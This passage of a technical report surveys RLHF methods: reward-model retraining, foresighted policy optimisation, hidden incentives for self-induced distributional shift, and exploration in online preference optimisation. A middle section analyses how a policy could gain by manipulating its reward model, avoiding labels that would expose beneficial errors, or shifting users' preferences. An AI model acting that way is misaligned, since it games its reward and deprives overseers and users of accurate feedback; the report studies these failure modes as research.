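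For preference labels, the error is the reward model's overconfidence. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning and the true chance is 60%, the error is 0.2. The team estimates this error from the change in the score difference between the two answers. In the language-model experiment described below, the estimate had the right sign for 92.7% of 3,649 candidate answers.

### Simulations with known true values

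In the main simulation, each output was a point in 10 dimensions, and its true value fell steeply with distance from one ideal point. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model received five new outputs with their true values. It trained on the latest 50 samples, which covered only the last ten rounds.

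The standard policy first moved towards the ideal point and then drifted away. With the correction, the policy converged on that point, and the result held across five random seeds. However, the correction used the true values, which the standard policy did not have. The experiment is missing a comparison with a standard policy whose reward also includes some of the true value but no term for the policy's effect on the reward model.

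A simpler simulation shows how retraining can fail despite correct labels. Outputs had 50 features, only three of which affected the true value, and the reward model was linear with weights $w$. With a quadratic penalty on the output, the best output under this model is proportional to $w$. All the labelled outputs then lie on one line, so refitting can lengthen or shorten $w$ but can't change its direction. If the first reward model gives some weight to irrelevant features, every later one keeps its weights in the same proportions. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for an idealised version in which the policy responds perfectly in each round, and show that retraining settles beyond the best point on the line.

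In that simulation, $\gamma$ was 0.1 and the squared gradient at the ideal output was 12. The mixture formula gives a corrected score of $1.2U - 0.2r$ there, so the policy was again mostly following the true value.

### The test on TruthfulQA

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A preference label comparing that answer with a reference answer then updated the reward model's final layer. The finished policies answered all 817 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs, with no indication of which policy wrote them.

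| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from successive reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True preferences, against successive reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is statistically clear but hard to interpret. The correction used true-preference ratings of all eight candidates in every round, 4,000 in total, while standard training used only the 500 labels for the reward model. The ratings came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which scored answers by the probability it assigned to their words. Favouring answers that score well keeps the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The correction's advantage may therefore have little to do with foresight.

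The second comparison is fairer, because both policies used the same number of labels. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The test covers only variation between prompts, and each method had one training run, so a different random seed might have changed the result. The third row is another reason for caution, because the policy with true preferences beat the other corrected policy by slightly more than it beat the standard one.

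The corrections did not noticeably affect general knowledge. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

### Why retraining failed here and helped elsewhere

Gauthier and colleagues describe retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits. In their more detailed account, by the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy has moved to another region that the reward model scores inaccurately. A reward model that keeps only 50 samples can also lose what it learned about earlier regions. Retraining did not teach the reward model that bad outputs were good, because every label in the 10-dimensional simulation was correct.

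Two further tests with standard training support this account. Keeping all the data, 20,000 samples by the end, let the policy approach the ideal point without correction, but a buffer of 500 samples did not reliably prevent collapse. A larger reward model, with two layers of 256 units and about 69,000 parameters instead of 1,400, largely eliminated the problem even with the 50-sample buffer. Ackermann and colleagues likewise trace overoptimisation to reward models that cannot represent human judgement exactly.

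The simulations by Wolf and colleagues differ in these two ways and in several others:

| Difference | Gauthier and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues | Who tested its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data kept | Latest 50 samples | 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons | Both: keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | About 1,400 parameters | 70 or 160 million | Both: larger models did better |
| Policy between rounds | Continued | Restarted in the most reliable runs | Only Wolf and colleagues: restarting helped |
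| Reward model between rounds | Continued | Trained afresh | Neither |
| Labels and rounds | 5 labels in each of 4,000 rounds | 1,000 labels in each of 4 rounds | Neither |

Data retention and capacity therefore have the best support as explanations, but neither is necessary for retraining to help. Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved even with only the latest 1,000 comparisons and far fewer parameters than the gold model. Restarts may have protected Wolf and colleagues' policies, but Gauthier and colleagues' policy succeeded without restarts once the reward model kept all its data. No experiment varied restarts and data retention together in the 10-dimensional setting.

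Frequent retraining does not by itself cause collapse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports good results from updating the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, although earlier online methods deteriorated after a number of batches. But the new labels must contain new information. When *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) refitted a reward model's final layer to labels derived from that model's own scores, the gains were limited.

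The company's cheapest precaution is to keep its old labels, as long as its standards haven't changed. It can also try a larger reward model before changing how it trains the policy.

### A reason to manipulate the data

Giving a policy credit for its effect on future data can also do harm. Krueger and colleagues warned of this in 2020, using the term auto-induced distributional shift for what this report calls self-induced drift. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, and the accuracy measure does not favour the first. Similarly, a system judged by human feedback could score better by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

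They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. An algorithm that considers only the current step normally has no reason to invest in changing later data. The researchers tested whether this protection survives changes to the training method. In one test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
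|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is responding to an incentive that its designers meant to hide from it.

Ordinary training almost always passed, but population-based training often failed, especially with large populations and frequent selection. Population-based training trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but selection favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

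Even a method without selection can fail. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeats its previous move, so most of its data come from cooperating after cooperation (a reward of 0) and defecting after defection (−0.5). This makes cooperation look better than it is for the current round. The failures occurred only with a specially chosen starting point; otherwise, the learner always defected.

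A supervised version of the test gave a similar result. The learner predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often accepted more error in the current round to make the next round easier to predict.

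Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles changed readers' interests and affected which readers kept using the service. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it is evidence about the training method and not about real readers.

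Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. It brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not reduce the drift in the recommender simulation.

A company could create this kind of selection unintentionally. If it trained twenty policies and kept those that scored highest after each reward-model update, it would favour policies whose outputs had shifted the reward model to their advantage.

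### When foresight corrects errors and when it exploits them

Foresighted policy optimisation deliberately gives the policy the kind of incentive that Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden. Whether this is safe depends on what the policy can gain by changing the reward model.

In one case, the policy can raise its average score under the refitted reward model only by raising the average true value of its outputs. Suppose the team refits the reward model by least squares to the current policy's outputs alone, the labels are correct, and the model includes a freely adjustable constant. The model's errors on those outputs must then average zero, because otherwise shifting the constant would improve the fit. The policy's average score after refitting therefore equals the average true value of its outputs, even if the reward model is too simple to rank individual outputs well.

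Pooling old labels weakens the guarantee, because the errors then average zero over the whole pool rather than over the current outputs. Keeping old data helped the standard policy in the simulation, but it could let a foresighted policy gain somewhat from the errors.

Preference labels can break the guarantee completely, because they determine only differences between scores. In the length example, suppose people compare each answer with a 100-word reference answer, whose true quality is 3. To reproduce their preferences, the reward model needs

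$$\phi(x-1) = (4x-x^2)-3 = (x-1)(3-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi = 3-x$$

Without the length penalty, the policy's score after refitting is $(3-x)x$, which peaks at 2.25 for 150 words and falls to 2 at 200 words. But true quality is 3.75 at 150 words and 4 at 200. The foresighted policy gives worse answers because they lead the reward model to score everything higher, including the reference answer. Subtracting the reference answer's score removes this incentive and makes 200 words the highest-scoring length again.

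The effective reward that Gauthier and colleagues derive for comparisons uses the policy's own score without this subtraction, so it is vulnerable to the problem. Their simplified correction is safer because it mainly penalises overconfidence about the answer itself. But it still depends on its source of true preferences, so if reviewers prefer confident mistakes, the correction will favour those mistakes too.

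*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward it arrives at depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Otherwise, the agent may steer what it learns or refuse to learn at all.

In their example, an agent asks a parent whether it should become a banker, which pays 10, or a doctor, which pays 1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent avoids asking, remains officially undecided and takes the banker's money. It values this plan at 4.9, but its reward by the correct standard is −0.1. A foresighted policy could similarly stop giving answers whose labels would expose an error that benefits it. The reviewers might never see the error, because the policy produces the items they review.

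To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues define the reward as what the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In their tests, agents trained this way neither avoided questions nor asked pointless ones. For the company, this would mean learning the reward from verdicts on a fixed older model's answers. The current policy could not influence those verdicts, but as it changed, fewer of them would apply to the answers customers receive.

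## Exploration in online preference optimisation

Even a policy without foresight can prevent experts from seeing useful answers, because it rarely generates them. Researchers have tried to solve this by rewarding unusual answers, changing how the policy samples, or choosing more carefully which answers people label. Since 2025, several papers have argued that ordinary sampling is often enough.

### Direct preference optimisation

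Most of this work builds on DPO, which needs no separate reward model because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\log Z(x)$, so every policy implies a reward for each answer. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels in a comparison. If a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

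$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 when the policy gives the preferred answer 80% of the time. If people prefer that answer 73% of the time, the policy fits this rate only when it gives the answer about 22,000 times as often as the other, so with a small $\tau$ even a mild preference leads the policy to give one answer almost every time.

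DPO originally used a fixed set of preference pairs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes an online version in which the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the policy trains on all the pairs so far. Iterative DPO does the same with a large batch of pairs per round. New kinds of answer come only from the policy's own randomness, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration.

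### Answers too rare to label

An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears once in 1,000 samples on average. If the company's experts compare 300 pairs a week, there is a 55% chance that none of that week's 600 answers is the rare one.

Training on other answers can make a rare good answer rarer. Suppose the starting policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and $\tau$ is 0.25. The best policy would give C 85% of the time. If the learner has learned the rewards of A and B from the labels, but C's implied reward is still 0, the policy shifts almost entirely to A. The probability of C falls to about 0.0036%, or once in 28,000 samples, which is 46 weeks of labelling.

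Xie and colleagues prove that such delays can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. They construct a problem with only two answers in which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for

$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds of one pair each. This is about 260 rounds when $\tau$ is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01. The proof uses a starting policy chosen to be unhelpful, so the result shows what can happen and not what usually does.

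### XPO: optimism without a reward estimate

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each pair, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After $t$ pairs, the next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i) \;+\; \text{the DPO loss on all pairs so far}$$

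where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The new term makes the reference policy's answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others.

Unlike the upper-confidence-bound methods described earlier, XPO calculates no margin for uncertainty, but its bonus makes the policy optimistic in a similar way. Let $V(x)$ be the highest value any policy can achieve on a prompt after the KL penalty. For the best policy and any answer $y$,

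$$V(x) = r(x,y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The reward and reference probability of a given answer $\tilde y$ are fixed, so a lower $\pi(\tilde y|x)$ corresponds to a higher $V(x)$. A policy that assigns low probability to the reference answers therefore behaves as if better answers were available.

Suppose the reference policy gives a common answer 99.9% of the time and answer C 0.1% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.25, and no labelled pair has included C. A policy that keeps these proportions implies that both answers are equally good, while a policy that gives each answer half the time implies that C's reward is higher by 1.73. Both policies fit the existing labels equally well, but the bonus favours the second. That policy earns a high reward if C is good. Otherwise, the experts soon see C next to the common answer, and training on their labels corrects the policy.

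This correction depends on the pair including the common answer. If the current policy wrote both answers and strongly preferred C, most pairs would compare C with itself. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both answers from the current policy can stop the method from exploring properly when $\tau$ is small. They allow other sources for the second answer, including a mixture of all earlier policies.

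Leaving out constants and logarithms of $T$, the final policy's shortfall after $T$ pairs is at most of order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the implied rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The coverability $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover all of these policies:

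$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_\mu\max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

In the example with two answers, the reference policy covers C badly, because a policy that always gives C does so 1,000 times as often. A sampler that gives each answer half the time reduces this ratio to 2. The bound depends on this smaller ratio, so it doesn't get worse when the starting policy rarely gives a good answer. But coverability can be as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous for long texts, so the bound is useful only if the policies have much in common. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is also large, at about 22,000 for a maximum reward of 5.

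Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with another model supplying the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model, and a correction removes the advantage of length. XPO's final win rate there was 29.4%, against 27.3% without the bonus. On Arena-Hard it was 27.2%, against 24.9%. After the first round, XPO had been slightly behind on both. They warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be noise.

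### COPO: counting similar answers

XPO treats an answer as new if the reference policy rarely gives it, whether or not the experts have already labelled it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, instead count how often an answer has appeared. Their method, COPO, adds the following bonus to the DPO objective:

$$\alpha\,E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

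$N(x,y)$ is the number of times the answer has appeared before, and $\lambda$ keeps the bonus finite. If $\lambda$ is 1, the bonus is 1 for an answer that has not appeared before, 0.5 for one that has appeared three times and 0.1 for one that has appeared 99 times.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so COPO needs an approximate count that treats similar answers alike. To get one, the method flips a fair coin each time an answer appears and records 1 or −1. A small network is trained to predict the flips from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for an answer that has appeared $m$ times is the average of its $m$ flips. The square of that average has an expected value of $1/m$, so squaring the network's prediction, and averaging over many coins to reduce noise, gives an estimate of $1/m$. Similar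 answers have similar internal representations, so a slight rewording should not make an answer count as new.

Bai and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B over three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote one new answer per prompt, and a small ranking model compared it with two stored answers. The best and worst of the three became the training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SELM is a bonus method similar to XPO.

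| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.4% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3, online DPO | 30.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3, SELM | 31.1% | 33.5% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3, COPO | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% |

COPO was ahead in every round, but its lead was largest in the first. If exploration helped mainly by finding better answers for later rounds to build on, the lead should have grown. In the last Zephyr round, answers became longer and the corrected win rate fell. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer answers, because lengthening an answer is an easy way to make it new.

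### PILAF: changing the sampling rule

PILAF changes how the policy writes the pairs and leaves the DPO loss alone. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, define two variants of the current policy, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, which give more and less weight to answers with a high implied reward. For each token, they combine the logits $h$ of the current policy (the scores that determine its token probabilities) with those of the reference policy:

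$$h^+ = (1+\tau)h - \tau h_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad h^- = (1-\tau)h + \tau h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Half the time, the current policy writes both answers as usual. Otherwise, $\pi^+$ writes one and $\pi^-$ writes the other.

Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens equal probability, the current policy gives the first 88%, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Then $\pi^+$ gives the first token 90% and $\pi^-$ gives it 86%. These small differences compound, so over 100 such tokens, $\pi^+$ is about nine times as likely as the current policy to pick the first token every time.

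The rule corrects a mismatch between the preference loss and the true objective. If the true reward difference is 1 and the policy implies 0, the predicted preference rate is off by 23 percentage points. If the true difference is 5 and the policy implies 4, it is off by only 1 point, so the loss barely changes, even though the reward error is 1 in both cases. Compared with ordinary sampling, the exact version of the method multiplies the chance of labelling a pair with an implied difference of 2 by 2.4, relative to a pair with an implied difference of 0. Feng and colleagues prove that, with this sampling, DPO's gradient points in the direction that most improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

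They tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with about 161,000 prompts, using a reward model to simulate the human labels. The value in this table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence:

| How the pairs arose | Value, iterative DPO | Value, online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implied reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| XPO's pairing and bonus | −12.80 | −8.96 |
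| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the iterative test, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels, but it uses about 1.5 times as much compute per pair as ordinary sampling. XPO came second in one setting and last in the other, so its benefit appears to depend on the training procedure.

PILAF does little to help find the answer with probability 0.001. Both variants start from the current policy's probabilities, and $\pi^-$ moves only a tenth of the way back towards the reference when $\tau$ is 0.1. PILAF makes labels more useful on answers the policy can readily produce, but it isn't designed to find answers the policy hardly ever writes.

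### APO and active DPO: choosing what to label

A team can also let the policy write as usual and select which prompts or pairs to label. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues did this in 2024 with active preference optimisation (APO). It describes each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and labels the pair with the largest

$$\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{M^{-1}}$$

where $M$ accumulates the feature differences between pairs that already have labels. Suppose 100 labelled pairs differed by one unit in length and four by one unit in politeness. The score is then 0.1 for another pair that differs in length and 0.5 for one that differs in politeness, so APO picks politeness. Das and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ labels, while choosing prompts at random can leave a constant shortfall.

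Active DPO, which Ji, He and Gu proposed the same year, requests a label only when the policy's implied rewards for two answers are close. Otherwise it trains on the preference that the policy predicts. In their tests, it matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. However, if the policy confidently prefers the worse answer, training reinforces the mistake without anyone checking it. Google DeepMind has applied a related rule to a 9-billion-parameter model, choosing pairs by how much information they are expected to provide.

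Neither selection rule creates new answers. If C never appears among the candidates, no uncertainty score can select it.

### What changes between rounds

The methods differ in what they update as the policy moves:

| Method | Updated each round | Pairs in each update | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Policy | All so far | Fixed |
| COPO | Policy and answer counter | The current portion of the dataset, with new answers | Replaced by the latest policy |
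| PILAF | Policy and its two variants | Newly collected ones | Fixed |

Old pairs remain valid training data under all three methods, as old labels do in DAgger, but how informative they are about the current policy's answers changes as the policy does. All three methods also assume that prompts keep coming from the same source. They allow for self-induced drift in the answers but not for outside drift in what customers ask or experts prefer.

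Because COPO uses a new reference policy each round, its policies can move further from the starting model than the value of $\tau$ suggests. If every round fitted the same rewards exactly, three rounds would multiply the starting probabilities by $e^{3r/\tau}$, as if the KL penalty had been one third as strong. Bai and colleagues also retrain the counter on answers from the previous policy, so an answer that was common two rounds ago could count as new again.

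### The case for plain sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result that challenges the need for bonuses. It analyses a method that fits a reward to all the pairs so far and samples from the policy that is best for that reward, with no bonus. The method's regret grows only as $\log T$, the same rate as for optimistic methods.

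The reason is that the KL penalty itself prevents the policy from abandoning any answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then every policy that is optimal for some reward satisfies

$$e^{-1/\tau} \le \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le e^{1/\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is 1, the probability of the 0.001 answer never falls below 0.00037, so the answer keeps appearing. When $\tau$ is 0.1, that lower limit is 0.000000045. The regret bound contains the factor $e^{1/\tau}$, which optimistic methods avoid.

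The penalty also determines how much a rare answer is worth finding, because regret here compares the learner with the best policy after the penalty. In this example, C has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001, and the common answer has a reward of 0:

| $\tau$ | Best policy's use of C | Value lost by keeping the starting policy | Factor $e^{1/\tau}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.0007 | 2.7 |
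| 0.25 | 5% | 0.012 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.31 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 0.65 | 490 million |

Missing C has almost no effect on performance when the penalty is strong, because even the best policy would seldom use it. When the penalty is weak, missing C hurts performance a lot and the guarantee for plain sampling helps little. The impossibility result for online DPO applies only when $\tau$ is below about 0.087, so it doesn't contradict the $\log T$ bound.

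Wu and colleagues' simulations used $\tau = 1$ and six possible answers, conditions that favour plain sampling, and its regret was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods. Like XPO, their algorithm takes the second answer in each pair from the reference policy, so a rare answer has another chance to appear.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compare the two approaches more closely. The earlier bounds grow with the eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the old data, and which can be large for flexible models. Wang and colleagues remove it from the bound for plain sampling. For directly observed rewards, the regret is at most of order

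$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{2/\tau}\,\log T\,\log\frac{N_R T}{\delta}$$

where $N_R$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The price is the factor $e^{2/\tau}$. They conclude that plain sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and bonuses have the better one as it weakens. As a rough guide, if the eluder dimension were 1,000, the guarantees would cross at a $\tau$ of about 0.3.

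Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that XPO's impossibility result concerns whether a learner ever sees the good answer, not how fast it improves afterwards. In their analysis, each batch of labels moves the policy towards the best one, so the next batch contains more relevant answers. For a target error of $\varepsilon$ and a coverage threshold $C$, online DPO needs about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, while any method that samples only from the starting policy can need $C/\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these are $4.6C$ and $10{,}000C$.

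This speed requires each batch to be larger than the threshold, which can grow exponentially with the distance to the best policy. A team with 300 labels a week might never reach that threshold. Kim and colleagues also assume that the best policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Each of their updates uses only the newest batch.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains an even stronger guarantee by judging only the answer that the learned reward ranks highest. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs, because the learner can identify the best answer long before it has the right probabilities for all the others. The proof requires that the best answer lead the rest by a clear margin and that the reference policy already be able to produce it. The limit could still be high if the reference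 policy produces that answer extremely rarely.

### Bonuses that do not reward novelty

A second objection is that some bonuses don't encourage exploration. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), XPO, SELM and a third method, VPO, all fit a reward to the labels while favouring rewards that allow a high best value:

$$\max_r\Big\{-\text{loss}(r) + \alpha\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\Big\}$$

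$J$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that this bonus leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. Adding 10 to every answer's reward increases the bonus by 10 without affecting the fit to the labels or the policy. The foresighted policy in the earlier length example had a similar loophole. The paper also shows that, for several alternatives to the KL penalty, the bonus is counterproductive because it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

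The proof applies to the bonus as the formula states it, but the working versions of the three methods differ from the formula. XPO, for example, lowers the probability of particular reference answers, which adding a constant to all rewards can't do. Li and colleagues classify these working versions as special cases of their own framework, in which the bonus must favour an answer more strongly the less often past policies gave it. In practice they use the reference policy in place of past policies, so an answer can still count as rare after several rounds of labels.

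They ran three rounds on two models and measured how often the results beat the original model on new prompts, with a reward model as judge:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| The bonus as the formula states it | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Three versions of the new bonus | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

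The first two rows are identical, as the proof implies. Each of the older methods helped one model and hurt the other. The new bonuses helped both, but only by 1 to 3 points, and a standard measure of variety in the answers' wording barely changed.

The gains were larger where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. After training on the remaining 12,000, they gave each policy 16 attempts at each problem from three benchmarks. Ordinary DPO solved 56.9% of them on average, and the new bonuses raised this to between 61.9% and 62.8%. An automatic checker marked the answers, so labels were far cheaper than expert judgements.

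### When a bonus is likely to help

The guarantees for plain sampling and for exploration bonuses mostly cover different settings. Plain sampling has strong guarantees when the KL penalty is large relative to the range of rewards, or when the starting policy gives good answers often enough for a batch to contain some. The guarantees for bonuses matter most when the penalty is weak and good answers are rare under the starting policy but easy for some other sampler to reach. Both assume that the model can represent the true preferences and that training finds the best fit in every round. The second assumption is harder to meet with a bonus, because XPO's extra term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect training to become harder as $\tau$ shrinks.

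Before adding a bonus, the company could check whether its model already produces good answers. It could have the current model write 30 answers to each of 20 difficult questions for which its experts already know what a good answer looks like. If about one answer in 30 is good, ordinary sampling will supply roughly 20 good answers among the 600 that the experts see each week, and a rule such as PILAF may get more from those labels. If none of the 600 test answers is good, the true rate is probably below 0.5%. A bonus may then help, but having an expert write a few good answers for the model to imitate might be cheaper than waiting for the model to produce one.

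## Google DeepMind's experiment on updating the policy and its uncertainty together

Most of the exploration methods above gathered labels in three large rounds, so a method could collect thousands of labels before any of them influenced which answers came next. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind instead updated the policy, the reward model and the reward model's uncertainty estimates after every 64 preference labels. Its best procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of the standard procedure with 200,000. At 300 labels a week, the company would need about 15 months to collect 20,000 labels and almost 13 years to collect 200,000.

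### Four ways of collecting labels

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, and the training set held 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences replaced human raters throughout the experiment, choosing the better of two responses. The experiment also used this reward model to evaluate each policy by its win rate against the starting model.

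| Procedure | Policy that writes the labelled responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy throughout | Ignores uncertainty |
| Periodic | Replaced every 400 batches | Ignores uncertainty |
| Online | Updated after every batch | Ignores uncertainty |
| Information-directed | Updated after every batch | The pair on which 100 small networks disagree most |

With the same number of labels, all three alternatives did much better than the offline procedure, and the information-directed one improved most. According to a newsletter review's reading of the curves (The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*), the periodic and plain online runs helped but did not match the information-directed run.

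The gap between the offline and online curves mainly reflects fresh responses, and the gap between the online and information-directed curves mainly reflects the choice of pairs. The second gap may also reflect the information-directed reward model's larger head, which had two hidden layers of 1,024 units instead of a single linear layer. No win-rate curve shows the larger head with ordinary pairs, so the tenfold saving can only be attributed to all the changes together.

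The periodic run also provides little evidence about small numbers of labels. Four hundred batches of 64 make 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels the run's responses were still coming from the starting policy.

### One hundred networks on a shared backbone

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which leaves out epistemic uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* points out. Asghari and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $Z$ and can give a different score for each value of $Z$. The spread of these scores is the uncertainty estimate.

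A large shared network, the backbone, first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$. For $Z$ from 1 to 100, the score is

$$r(y|x,Z) = m_0(h) + p_Z(h) + d_Z(h)$$

Here $m_0$ is the main reward estimate, $p_Z$ is a small "prior" network whose random weights never change, and $d_Z$ is a small network that learns from the labels. When $Z$ is 0, the score is just $m_0(h)$, and this score trains the policy.

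The random priors help keep the networks from all agreeing about an unfamiliar kind of response. Suppose the priors of two networks add 0.6 and −0.4 to the score difference between two responses. After many labels on similar pairs, the trainable parts learn to cancel these amounts, and the two networks agree. On an unfamiliar pair, the trainable parts have learned no such correction, so the priors keep the predictions apart.

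This protection depends on the backbone. If it represents a valid proof and a subtly invalid one almost identically, all 100 networks will score the two proofs almost equally, and the pair will look uninformative.

After each batch, the researchers updated the main estimate, then froze the backbone and updated each of the 100 trainable networks on the same labels. The additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

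### Choosing the most informative pair

For every prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which can form 120 pairs. The pair that goes to the rater is the one with the greatest variance in predicted preference across the 100 networks:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x, Z)\big]$$

One of the prompts asked whether a comment about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers was negative or positive. The responses in the table are real, but the predictions are invented and come from four networks instead of 100:

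| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| "positive" and "Neutral" | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0725 |

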